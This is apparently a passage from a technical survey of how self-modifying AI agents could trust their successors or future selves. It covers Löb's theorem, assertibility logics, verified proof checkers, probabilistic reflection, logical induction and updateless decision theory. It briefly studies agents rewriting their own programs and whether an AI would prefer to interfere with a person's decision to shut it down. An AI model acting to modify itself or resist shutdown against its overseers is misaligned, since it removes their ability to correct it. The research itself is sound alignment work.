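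A simple repair is to let □F permit any action that F permits. But the machine might prove "F or □F" without being able to prove either part. It might also prove that each of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on is provable, without being able to prove that F(n) holds for every n. Weaver considers deleting every □ before deciding whether a sentence permits an action, but this can turn truths into falsehoods. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. Without the □, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

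Weaver's own solution uses assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which may be any convincing argument and need not be a formal proof in a particular system. Write A(φ) for "φ is assertible". Weaver's axioms let A pass through the logical connectives as expected. For instance, if φ(n) is assertible for every number n, then so is the statement that φ(n) holds for every n. Another axiom, called capture, is φ → A(φ). Weaver does not include the converse, A(φ) → φ, as an axiom because it would amount to assuming that all justifications are correct, including any that relied on that axiom.

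These rules let sentences refer to themselves without contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, then by capture it is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false, and by capture again, "L is false" is assertible. To reach a contradiction, one would have to prove that L is not assertible. The rules would allow this if A(L) implied L, but they do not include that implication. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false, for sentences that contain A.

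Now take Peano arithmetic, or any stronger system in the same language, and add A with these axioms. Add one more axiom, that all the others are assertible. Weaver shows that the resulting system proves the following about itself:

1. Every axiom is assertible. For the last axiom, this follows by capture.
2. If φ and φ → χ are assertible, so is χ.
3. Every line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, so every theorem of the system is assertible.

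In this sense the system proves its own soundness, with "assertible" in place of "true". It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. The machine can follow what Weaver calls the box rule, which lets it act on A(φ) whenever it may act on φ. If its assistant proves F, then F is assertible and the machine may act. The rule also covers the other two cases, because A distributes over "or" and "every".

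Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the new one never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or that such a statement is assertible. An outsider who believes the original system is sound therefore has good reason to accept the box rule for statements of arithmetic. The agent has less reason to accept it because, as Weaver points out, all his axioms about A hold even if every sentence counts as assertible, including 0 = 1. On that reading, a proof that every theorem is assertible gives the agent no reason to believe the theorems.

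Adding an axiom that 0 = 1 is not assertible would make the system inconsistent. The system already proves that L is false and that "L is false" is assertible. If L were also assertible, a contradiction would be assertible, which the new axiom rules out. The system would then prove that L is not assertible. Since this is what L states, the system would prove L both true and false. The agent can therefore prove that its theorems are assertible only in a system that cannot rule out that every statement is assertible.

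The box rule also does not cover an agent that hands over its work to a successor. The agent has to approve every judgement the successor will make, rather than judging one sentence at a time as it does with an assistant. Weaver's first suggestion is to let the second agent think but not act, which turns it back into an assistant. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own program it may rewrite.

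If the second agent must act, he offers a chain of agents that all reason in one system. The system has extra symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms stating that each κ is one more than the next. Agent i may act only if it can prove that the action makes the goal G assertible κᵢ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that G holds. The first agent can approve the second like this:

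1. If I switch on the second agent, it will take some action.
2. It will take an action only if the system proves that the action makes G assertible κ₂ times over.
3. Whatever the system proves is assertible.
4. So if I switch it on, G is assertible κ₂ + 1 times over, which is κ₁ times.

The second agent can approve a third in the same way. Ordinary whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever, but any proof uses only finitely many of the symbols, so the system is consistent. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts the problem as it stands has a more natural solution. Fallenstein's method also used an unspecified number, and this one has a similar drawback. The first agent never proves that the goal will be achieved, only that this is assertible many times over, and it has no rule for removing the layers of assertibility.

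### Proving consistency in a weaker sense

Other logicians have looked for systems that prove their own consistency. Dan Willard, a computer scientist who worked on the problem from the early 1990s, found some by weakening arithmetic. His systems are built on operations such as subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than the numbers they are applied to. The systems can describe products, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

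This matters because multiplication makes numbers grow very fast. Squaring 10 repeatedly, 30 times in all, gives a number with over a billion digits. The proof of Gödel's second theorem relies on a system being able to show, for any proof, that there is a longer proof about it. Willard's systems cannot show this in general, because they cannot prove that numbers large enough to encode the longer proofs exist. They can still include translated versions of many theorems of ordinary arithmetic. But in the versions that keep addition, the proof of consistency covers only a restricted style of proof. An agent also needs soundness, which is a stronger property than consistency.

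Artemov has recently argued that Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, if consistency is stated in the way he attributes to the mathematician David Hilbert. On this view, consistency is a series of claims, one for each derivation D, that D contains no contradiction. A proof of the series is a procedure that turns any D into a proof that D contains no contradiction, together with a proof that the procedure always works.

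Artemov's procedure relies on D containing only finitely many formulas. Peano arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, though not for all its formulas at once. It can therefore prove that every line of D is true, and so that 0 = 1 is not among them. It can also prove that the procedure works for every D. This does not contradict Gödel, because the procedure never yields a proof of the single sentence stating that no derivation contains a contradiction.

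An agent would need that single sentence. Weaver gives a quick argument that any formal system S that includes Peano arithmetic proves that every claim in the series is provable. If a number g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S, a calculation in S can verify this. If g does encode such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything. The argument works even if one of S's axioms falsely states that S is inconsistent. Artemov's procedure gives a much better reason for each claim, but the agent, like Weaver's machine, knows that every instance is provable and still cannot act on the general claim.

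### Justified belief as a predicate

These difficulties might seem to come from demanding formal proof, which people rarely have for anything. Schuster and Horsten (2022), in *On the pure logic of justified belief*, study justified belief in general. They imagine an agent called Catrin and write J(φ) for "Catrin justifiably believes φ". Her beliefs may concern anything, including her own beliefs. Their base theory adds three principles to Peano arithmetic:

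- Closure: if Catrin justifiably believes φ and "if φ then χ", she justifiably believes χ.
- Coherence: she never justifiably believes an explicit contradiction.
- Necessitation: if the theory proves φ, she justifiably believes φ.

This theory is consistent, but it leaves out self-trust. The natural principle to add is J(J(φ) → φ), for every φ. It does not require Catrin's justified beliefs to be true. It requires only that she be justified in thinking, of each one, that if she justifiably believes it, it is true. Even this leads to a contradiction. Gödel's method gives a sentence k that the theory proves equivalent to "Catrin does not justifiably believe k", and the argument then runs:

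1. J(¬J(k) → k), by necessitation, because of what k means.
2. J(J(k) → k), by self-trust.
3. J(k), by closure, since k follows whether or not she justifiably believes it.
4. k is false, because k states that line 3 is false.
5. J(¬k), by necessitation.
6. Catrin justifiably believes a contradiction, from lines 3 and 5, which coherence forbids.

Schuster and Horsten stress that an ordinary person could go through these steps, so the result does not depend on imagining an ideal reasoner. They also derive contradictions from other attractive principles, including positive and negative introspection. Positive introspection is the principle that if Catrin justifiably believes φ, she justifiably believes that she does. Negative introspection is the principle that if she doesn't justifiably believe φ, she justifiably believes that she doesn't.

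Catrin's justifications could be observations, testimony or test results, because the argument does not assume that her beliefs come from axioms or a proof checker. Replacing proof with a broader notion of justification therefore leaves the obstacle in place if that notion is all-or-nothing and obeys the three principles.

A few principles can be added safely, but they are hard to defend. One is that if Catrin justifiably believes that she justifiably believes φ, then she justifiably believes φ. Suppose she has a long proof of a theorem, which she and her colleagues have each checked several times, but it contains a subtle mistake. Schuster and Horsten think she is justified in believing that her belief in the theorem is justified, although her belief in the theorem is not. An engineer who relied on such a check of a successor AI could be in the same position.

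The closure principle may be the easiest to give up. Suppose Catrin invites ten people to a party, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of coming. If she justifiably believes of each guest that they will come, then by closure she justifiably believes that all ten will, although the probability of that is only about 35 per cent. Schuster and Horsten answer that she was never entitled to an unqualified belief about any single guest. This saves the principle, but their theory then covers few of the beliefs that an agent in an uncertain world acts on. Probabilistic accounts of self-trust start from degrees of confidence instead.

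Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives up positive introspection. He observes that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief have closure and necessitation, and either include positive introspection or let one derive it. If their agents can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows and the logics become inconsistent. His two alternatives require that knowledge be true, that beliefs be consistent, and that an agent know only what it believes. The stronger one also requires that an agent that believes φ not believe that it fails to know φ, while the weaker one requires only that it not know this.

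Ahrenbach proves that Löb's theorem is not derivable in either logic. But he also wants agents that can reason about self-referential sentences, and his treatment of knowledge fails for these sentences for another reason. Let k be the sentence "the agent does not know k". If the agent knew k, then k would be true, since whatever is known is true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know k. This proves k, so by necessitation the agent knows k, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague and David Kaplan published this paradox in 1960, and it does not use introspection. Ahrenbach's counterexamples to Löb's theorem come from models without such sentences, so they do not show that his logics would remain consistent if such sentences were added.

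Ahrenbach's treatment of belief alone fares better, because it has the same closure, coherence and necessitation as the consistent base theory for Catrin, but it does not give the agent self-trust. By the argument about Catrin, an agent would be inconsistent if it believed, for every claim it might believe, that the claim would be true if it believed it. Ahrenbach's agent avoids the contradiction by being modest, and has no more reason than before to accept a successor's conclusions in advance.

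### Provers that install their own replacements

Some working programs replace their own proof checkers without proving that their logic is sound. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built at the University of Texas at Austin, starts with a checker that accepts only very small steps. Its proofs are easy to check but extremely long, so Davis wrote a series of stronger checkers that take larger steps. Before Milawa installs a new checker, the present one has to verify a proof of this claim:

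If the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then there is a proof of φ that the original checker would accept.

In symbols, this is □ₙφ → □φ, where □ₙ refers to the new checker. Löb's theorem is no obstacle because the claim is about which proofs the two programs accept, not whether φ is true. Once Milawa has checked the proof, it accepts whatever the new checker accepts, because Davis programmed it to. Weaver described this simple repair for a machine with an assistant. The Gödel machine might adopt a faster checker in the same way if its designers gave it such a rule, without first proving that its later rewrites will be good.

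The new checkers are faster to use, but they can't prove anything that the original logic could not. Milawa also depends on that logic being sound. Magnus Myreen and Davis later used HOL4, a prover with a stronger logic, to prove that it is, and that the roughly 2,000 lines of code at Milawa's core follow it correctly, down to the machine code. The question of soundness then moves up to HOL4, as it moved from the parent to the grandparent.

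Researchers have done similar work on higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of HOL4. In 2006, John Harrison used the prover HOL Light to show that HOL without the axiom that there are infinitely many objects is consistent. To show that the full logic is consistent, he had to add an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets. Ramana Kumar and colleagues later formalised HOL inside HOL, including its rules for definitions, and verified an implementation. Their proof of soundness also assumes a sufficiently large universe of sets.

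In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool for HOL4 that takes a proof that φ is provable in HOL and returns φ, assuming that a very large set exists. With an infinite series of such assumptions, they could reproduce a version of Fallenstein's method for agents that replace themselves. Their work shows that a real prover can carry out these arguments, but the user still has to accept an assumption that HOL cannot justify.

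MetaCoq, a project to verify the proof assistant Coq inside Coq, has to make a similar assumption. In Coq, checking a proof means checking that a program has the right type, which sometimes requires running part of the program. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote such a checker in Coq and proved that it accepts only what Coq's rules allow. To prove that the checker always finishes, they had to assume that every computation the rules permit ends. This assumption implies that Coq's logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem Coq cannot prove the assumption. It is explicit, however, and a reader can see which part of the argument depends on it.

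In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes organising self-improving systems around such checks. A proposer, such as a person or a language model, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. A small trusted program, the gate, admits the change only if the evidence meets a fixed policy, so nobody has to trust the proposer. Amin argues that this has become practical because proof checkers now work at scale and language models can produce both changes and proofs.

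Her main example is a series of interpreters, programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs the one below, and a program can change how the interpreter above it works. The policy requires each change to be a conservative extension, which may add new behavior but must preserve what the system already did. One proposal makes a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that the expression (2 3 4) gives 24. The proposal comes with a proof in the language Lean, and the gate admits it. Afterwards, (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. The gate rejects it because there is no proof that it preserves the old behavior.

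This is close to a parent that checks each of its successor's proofs before anyone acts, so it doesn't have to trust proofs it hasn't seen. Amin's system can also change a gate's policy, but only through the gate one level up. Something at the end of the series still has to stay fixed, and in her example it is Lean's proof checker. This is the foundationalist answer to the regress, with a foundation small enough for people to inspect.

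Writing the policy would be much harder for a Friendly AI than for an interpreter. "Preserve the old behavior" has an exact meaning for an interpreter, but an AI that kept all its old behavior would also keep its mistakes. A policy of admitting only changes that are good for people would need a specification of what is good for people, which nobody has. Amin lists as an open question which combinations of system and gate can never work together.

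The systems compare as follows:

| System | What it can prove or check about itself | What it gives up or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic of proofs | If this particular t proves F, then F is true | Any general claim about proofs not yet found |
| Weaver's systems | Everything the system proves is assertible | The step from "assertible" to "true", and any proof that 0 = 1 is not assertible |
| Willard's arithmetics | The system is consistent, in some versions only for a restricted style of proof | The proof that every two numbers have a product |
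| Artemov's series proof | For each derivation, a proof that it contains no contradiction | The single statement that no derivation does |
| Schuster and Horsten's base theory | Catrin justifiably believes whatever the theory proves | Self-trust and introspection |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Beliefs are consistent and knowledge is true | Positive introspection; the rules for knowledge still fail if sentences can refer to themselves |
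| Milawa | A new checker accepts only what the original could prove | Any stronger logic; soundness comes from a proof in HOL4 |
| HOL inside HOL | The logic is sound, given a large enough universe of sets | A proof that such a universe exists |
| MetaCoq | The checker follows Coq's rules | A proof that all permitted computations end |
| Amin's gated interpreters | Each admitted change preserves the old behavior | Changes without a proof; the Lean checker stays fixed |

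## Trust based on probabilities

An agent in an uncertain world cannot prove most of what it relies on, so it has to act on claims it considers probable, including claims about its own future judgement. The argument about Catrin showed that all-or-nothing justified belief leads to the same kind of contradiction as proof. Degrees of belief avoid this kind of contradiction if the agent accepts a little uncertainty about what its own degrees of belief are.

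### Löb's theorem without certainty

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong worked through the proof of Löb's theorem with probability in place of provability. Write B₉₅φ for "the agent's probability for φ is at least 95 per cent". The three derivability conditions now need some slack:

- If S proves φ, then S proves that the agent's probability for φ is above any given figure short of 100 per cent.
- S proves that if B₉₅(φ → χ) and B₉₅φ, then B₉₀χ, because the two chances of error may add up.
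- S proves that if the agent's probability for φ is at least 95.1 per cent, then the agent is almost certain that B₉₅φ. The gap of 0.1 can be as small as we like, but it can't be zero.

Suppose that S proves B₉₀φ → φ. To imitate Löb, take a sentence ψ that means "if B₉₅ψ, then φ". The argument then runs as before until line 7, where it shows that φ is true if the agent's probability for ψ is at least 95.1 per cent. Proving ψ requires showing that 95 per cent is enough. A smaller gap can lower 95.1 to 95.001, but never to 95, so the proof stops there.

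Armstrong showed that no other proof could reach Löb's conclusion, using a counterexample in which φ is 0 = 1. S proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it also proves that the agent's probability for "0 = 1 is false" is above 90 per cent. If S can prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it proves that the agent's probability for 0 = 1 is below 10 per cent. S therefore proves that B₉₀(0 = 1) is false and, since a false condition implies anything, that B₉₀(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system cannot prove the same formula with □ in place of B₉₀.

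No theorem therefore prevents the parent at the dam from believing that if its successor is 99 per cent confident in a gate setting, the setting is about 99 per cent likely to keep the town dry. The slack in "about" could add up over many successors, but the agents can limit the total by halving the slack at each handover. If the first handover uses 0.5 per cent, the next 0.25 per cent, and so on, the total never reaches 1 per cent. This limit covers only uncertainty about the agents' own probabilities, so mistakes about rain and concrete still accumulate.

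### A probability that describes itself

Armstrong's argument assumes that an agent can have sensible probabilities for statements about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had just shown that this is possible. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem. Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a predicate for its own true sentences, because the language could then express "this sentence is not true". Christiano and his co-authors found that a language can instead contain its own probability function.

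The function, P, has to be coherent. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, this means that we can picture a weighted collection of possible worlds, each of which settles every sentence, with P(φ) as the total weight of the worlds where φ is true. Contradictions then get probability 0 and logical truths get 1. The language also has a symbol for P, so that sentences can refer to it. The reflection principle connects the function to the symbol. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

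if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(‘φ’) < b) = 1

The P outside the brackets is the agent's actual probability, and the P inside is the symbol for it in the agent's language. If the agent assigns rain a probability of 0.62, it is certain that this probability is between 0.61 and 0.63, between 0.6199 and 0.6201, and between any other two fractions on either side of 0.62. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.62.

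Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates the principle with the sentence W, "you assign this statement a probability less than 30 per cent". If the agent assigned W a probability of 0.2, it would be certain that this probability was below 0.3, and therefore certain that W was true. If it assigned 0.4, it would be certain that W was false. The only stable value is 0.3. The agent is then certain that its probability for W is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and assigns a 30 per cent chance to that probability being slightly below 0.3.

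A graph shows why such a value exists. The horizontal axis is the probability that the agent attributes to itself for W, and the vertical axis is the probability that it should then give W. The graph has height 1 below 0.3 and height 0 above it. At 0.3, every height from 0 to 1 is allowed, because the agent doesn't know which side of 0.3 its probability falls on, so a vertical segment joins the two flat parts. The diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, has to cross this graph, and it does so at 0.3.

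The general proof does the same for all sentences at once. It pairs each coherent assignment with the assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement about it of the form "P(φ) is between a and b". Mixing two coherent assignments gives another coherent assignment, and the pairing has no gaps. Under these conditions, a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some assignment is paired with itself. That assignment satisfies the reflection principle.

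Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding the assignment, and in fact no program can compute it. Suppose that a program could compute P to any desired accuracy, and that P gives probability 1 to the axioms of Peano arithmetic. We could then build a list of sentences:

1. Go through all the sentences of the language in order.
2. For each sentence φ, compute the probability of φ together with everything already on the list, and likewise for its negation. At least one of the two is above zero, so enough accuracy will reveal one that is.
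3. Add that sentence to the list and go on to the next.

The finished list would be consistent with Peano arithmetic and include either φ or its negation for every φ. J. Barkley Rosser's strengthened form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list. The argument applies to any coherent assignment that is certain of the axioms, whether or not it satisfies the reflection principle, because coherence requires the agent to be certain of all the axioms' consequences too. Yudkowsky therefore did not claim to have removed the Löbian obstacle. He wanted a version that a computer could run and a demonstration of an agent using it to modify itself.

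The assignment also makes the agent wrong about some of its own probabilities. Let G mean "the agent's probability for G is less than 1". If that probability were less than 1, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain of G, which is a contradiction. The probability is therefore exactly 1, and the agent is certain, falsely, that it is less than 1. The error is smaller than any positive fraction the agent could name.

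The agent can't believe the reflection principle in general either. Suppose it were certain that the principle held for all sentences. It would reason that if its probability for G were less than 1, it would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so the probability would be 1 after all. It would conclude that its probability for G is not less than 1, and would have to reject G despite being certain of it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this result by showing that an assignment that satisfies the principle cannot give any positive probability to its own coherence together with an inner version of the principle. As with Artemov's series of consistency proofs, the agent can have each instance without having the general claim.

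A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a problem with how such an agent makes decisions. Let H mean "the agent's probability for H is less than 0.1", which gives H a probability of 0.1. The agent can take $5, or take a gamble that pays $10 if H is false and nothing if H is true. The gamble is worth $9 on average. But the agent's probabilities can satisfy the principle and still make H more than 50 per cent likely given that the agent gambles, as long as the agent is sure that it won't. The agent then values the gamble at less than $5, so it never gambles and never gets evidence against its belief. Coherence and reflection do not determine what an agent should believe about actions that it never takes.

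Logicians have other ways to let probabilities refer to themselves. *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Saul Kripke's construction for truth, and assigns some troublesome sentences a range of probabilities, sometimes from 0 to 1. Reflective oracles, a related tool from MIRI, let idealised agents form hypotheses about agents like themselves. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) objects that such an oracle can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. No real computer could run one, and results based on it would not meet the Vingean principle.

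### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, does not require an agent's beliefs to be coherent at any particular time. Defenders of ordinary probability often argue that an agent whose beliefs break its rules will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the agent. A bookmaker who had already worked out all the logical consequences could always take money from an agent that had not. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that the agent's beliefs be hard to exploit.

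"Logical Induction" represents an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 per cent. Every day, a theorem prover adds to a public list of proved statements, and traders buy and sell shares. A trader is any program that computes its trades in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The trades may depend on the current prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in prices changes the trades only slightly.

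The logical induction criterion requires that no such trader make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every way the open statements could be settled, except those the theorem prover has already ruled out.

For example, suppose the market offers shares in "the nth digit of π is 7" for larger and larger n, long before anyone has computed the digits. If the price stayed around 20 cents and about a tenth of the digits were 7s, a trader could keep selling shares and make about 10 cents on each. The criterion rules this out, so the price must approach 10 cents, unless some quick program can find a better pattern.

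Prices that meet the criterion are computable. The algorithm gives every possible trader a budget, brings more traders into the market each day, and combines their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined order makes practically no profit, however the undecided sentences turn out. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, as one does for the reflection principle, but here each day's market involves only finitely many sentences, so a program can find the prices by search, though far too slowly for practical use.

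The self-trust theorem describes what the agent believes on day n about its beliefs on some later day f(n):

Eₙ(φ · h) ≳ p · Eₙ(h)

Eₙ is the expected value on day n, and φ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. h is 0 if the price of φ on the later day is p or less, and 1 if that price is clearly above p, with a short ramp in between. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". In words, the agent's current probability for φ, on the supposition that it will later give φ a probability above p, is already at least about p. The ramp prevents puzzles like W, which need a sharp boundary.

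The argument for the theorem resembles ordinary market speculation. Suppose the agent kept pricing claims at 70 cents, conditional on their later selling for more than 90. A trader could repeatedly buy on that condition and sell later, making more than 20 cents each time, with no limit on the total profit.

In the dam example, let φ mean that a certain gate setting will keep the town dry. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to tomorrow's price for φ being above 0.95. By the theorem, it gives a probability of at least about 0.475 to the price being above 0.95 and φ being true, without having to know what it will work out overnight. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that reasons by proof from having this kind of trust.

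The theorem doesn't bound how long the errors take to become small, and until then the program's probabilities can be almost anything. It also applies to one program that keeps running, so trusting a redesigned successor requires a separate argument. Finally, it covers the agent's future beliefs, but not whether the agent would approve of its future actions.

### Trusting its own actions

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* offered only "a very crude extension" of its methods to agents that maximise expected utility. Demski, who later worked on the problem, has lost interest in the approach through Löb's theorem. He explains in a comment on *Seeking Collaborators* that probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that proving safety properties of a whole system is a better aim than proving that every action is safe. He also reports that Sam Eisenstat has proved a limited tiling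 result for agents based on logical induction.

Eisenstat's agent chooses 0 or 1 on every turn, forever, and a known formula turns the whole sequence of choices into a score. On each turn, the agent uses a logical inductor's prices to choose the action with the higher expected score. The theorem shows that, for any k, the agent in the long run expects to gain nothing by spending the next k turns following a fixed schedule that a fast program could write out in advance, instead of choosing for itself. The theorem rescales the gain on each turn because later choices affect the score less and less. Without rescaling, the gain would shrink to zero however well the agent chose, and the result would be trivial.

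The proof assumes that the agent learns to value "whatever I do now" as highly as the best specific action, even if it imagines that up to k of its recent actions had been different. It then works backwards from the agent's trust in its last choice to its trust in the one before. An analysis of the proof found several obstacles to anything more general:

- The schedule ignores the environment. To compare itself with a program that reacts to events, the agent would have to simulate both the program and the events, which is what the Vingean principle is meant to avoid.
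- An agent gets no feedback on actions it never takes, such as a rewrite of its own program. The formula for the score gets round this by letting the agent work out what other choices would have earned. But an agent that reasons like this also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
- A later self may have forgotten something that the present self knows, so its opinion stops being a reliable guide.
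- Some environments could penalise whatever the agent predictably does. An agent in one of these would have a good reason to change.
- The number of turns k has to stay fixed. If it grew with time, the agent would need to trust more and more separate steps at once. A swimmer may know that anyone who keeps swimming will reach a distant island, and still stay ashore because they doubt that they will keep going at every stage.

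The last obstacle matters most for Friendly AI because builders want a chain of trust that lasts through a billion modifications. A guarantee that covers a fixed number of steps, starting at an unknown date, falls far short of that.

### Updateless decisions

The causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem wanted to rewrite itself before the predictor scanned it. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the motive for such rewrites. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations.

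Demski and colleagues give the example of counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, since paying would now only lose it $10. Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to bind itself to pay, whereas an updateless agent pays without being bound.

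Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. When it observes o, it takes the action a with the highest expected utility on the supposition "I respond to o with a". The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once. Both calculate expected utility using the agent's initial probabilities.

An example with buttons shows why Dai changed it. Someone offers the agent a green button and a red one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second time, and offers the buttons again. The agent wins $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares the complete policies and chooses green both times. UDT 1.0 has to make one choice while uncertain about the other. Let q be its probability that the other choice is green, whatever it does now:

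- Green is worth 10q dollars.
- Red is worth 5(1 − q) dollars.

Red is better when 5(1 − q) > 10q, that is, when q is less than one third. If q is 0.2, for example, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4. An agent that starts with this belief presses red on both occasions and wins $5, so its distrust of its other choice turns out to be accurate. This result depends on telling the agent which try it is on. If the two occasions looked identical to the agent, a single decision would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would press green.

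### Three theorems about self-modification

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say that a trustor trusts a trustee if, given the opportunity, it doesn't prefer to modify the trustee. This definition is relative to a list of possible modifications. The trustor and trustee may be the same agent at two moments, two AIs, or a person and an AI in either role. An AI that trusts a person doesn't prefer to interfere with the person's decisions, including a decision to shut it down.

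Their first theorem shows that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem assumes policy fairness, meaning that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behavior. For example, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron must do no better than one that only goes through the same motions and later behaves as if it had been rewired. Any policy that includes self-modification therefore scores the same as another that produces the same behavior without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one huge calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it has not already made.

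UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open. Theorem 2 shows that it does not strictly prefer to modify itself either, given an assumption called policy coordination. Under this assumption, whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent rates each action in that policy at least as highly as the action it actually takes. The red-button agent violates the assumption because pressing green both times is the better policy, but the agent rates pressing green as worse. In effect, the theorem excludes every case in which the agent has reason to doubt itself. Demski and colleagues say that the agent's trust then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

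Theorem 3 replaces both assumptions with five narrower ones:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | A modification is worth the same as the outwardly identical ordinary action, given that the agent already has the response that the modification would force |
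| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects to do at least as well if its other response is "whatever belongs to the best pair of actions" as it would with the best pair it can name |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that its best response to the other observation, judged separately, is also part of the best pair |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, but need not know which action this will produce |

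Suppose that the agent at the dam could rewire itself in the morning so that it will set the gate half open if it rains in the evening. The proof then goes as follows:

1. By fairness, rewiring is worth the same as an ordinary morning action together with a half-open gate in the evening.
2. That pair of actions can't be better than the best pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best morning action followed by whatever evening action belongs to the best pair.
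4. By action coordination, this is the evening action that the agent would pick if it judged the evening separately.
5. The agent knows that this is how it will choose. So it expects to do at least as well by leaving itself alone.

The agent reaches this conclusion by reasoning about its decision procedure, without predicting the evening's action, which is real progress over the other two theorems. But Demski and colleagues admit that the restriction to one changed response is severe. They think it can be relaxed a good deal, though perhaps never removed for agents that learn, because an agent that changes itself permanently never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences of the change.

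Demski and colleagues also criticize the assumption of faith in joint argmax. Suppose the morning agent estimates that a half-open gate will be worth 90 points, but that "whatever I choose this evening" will be worth only 80, because it may miscalculate. It would then prefer to commit to the half-open gate now. The assumption rules out this case by requiring the agent to know exactly how good its later choice will be, or to overestimate it, even if it doesn't know what the choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

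The theorems also do not rule out self-modification when an agent is indifferent. An agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself may see both options as equally good, and could modify itself anyway. Everitt and colleagues found the same weakness in Hibbard's proof about utility functions.

Demski and colleagues hope to replace the unrealistic assumptions with logical induction, but it fits awkwardly with UDT. An updateless agent relies on its starting beliefs, and a logical inductor's starting beliefs are more or less arbitrary because it has not had time to compute. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use what it later works out unless it has a reason not to. In a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them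 to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw. Nobody has yet made an agent treat the results of its own calculations the way it should treat these tosses.

### Agents stuck in distrust

An agent's doubts about itself can keep it behaving badly, a possibility that the assumptions about coordination exclude. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats an agent as a series of players, one for each moment, who share the same goal. One of its examples is Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He could work better tomorrow if he went to bed early, but he doesn't believe that tomorrow's Dean will make use of the rest. So he works late, sleeps badly, and does the same the next day.

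A small game has the same structure. Each day the agent chooses to earn 0, 1 or 2 points, and a point tomorrow is worth 0.9 points today. Its rule is to choose 1 as long as it has always chosen 1, and otherwise to choose 0 forever. Treat the agent on each day as a separate player who knows the rule. Today's player can choose 1 and expect a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, or choose 2 and get a total of 2, so it chooses 1. Every player is right about what the others would do and makes the best choice available, but the agent earns half of the 20 points it could have had by choosing 2 every day.

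The later players would have no reason to carry out this threat if one of them did choose 2, and the post acknowledges that such threats may not be credible. The red-button example doesn't depend on a threat, and it is also a clear case of failed trust in the sense that Demski and colleagues use. If q is 0.2 and the agent could rewire its other choice to green, it would want to modify itself in this way because doing so would raise its expected winnings from $4 to $10.

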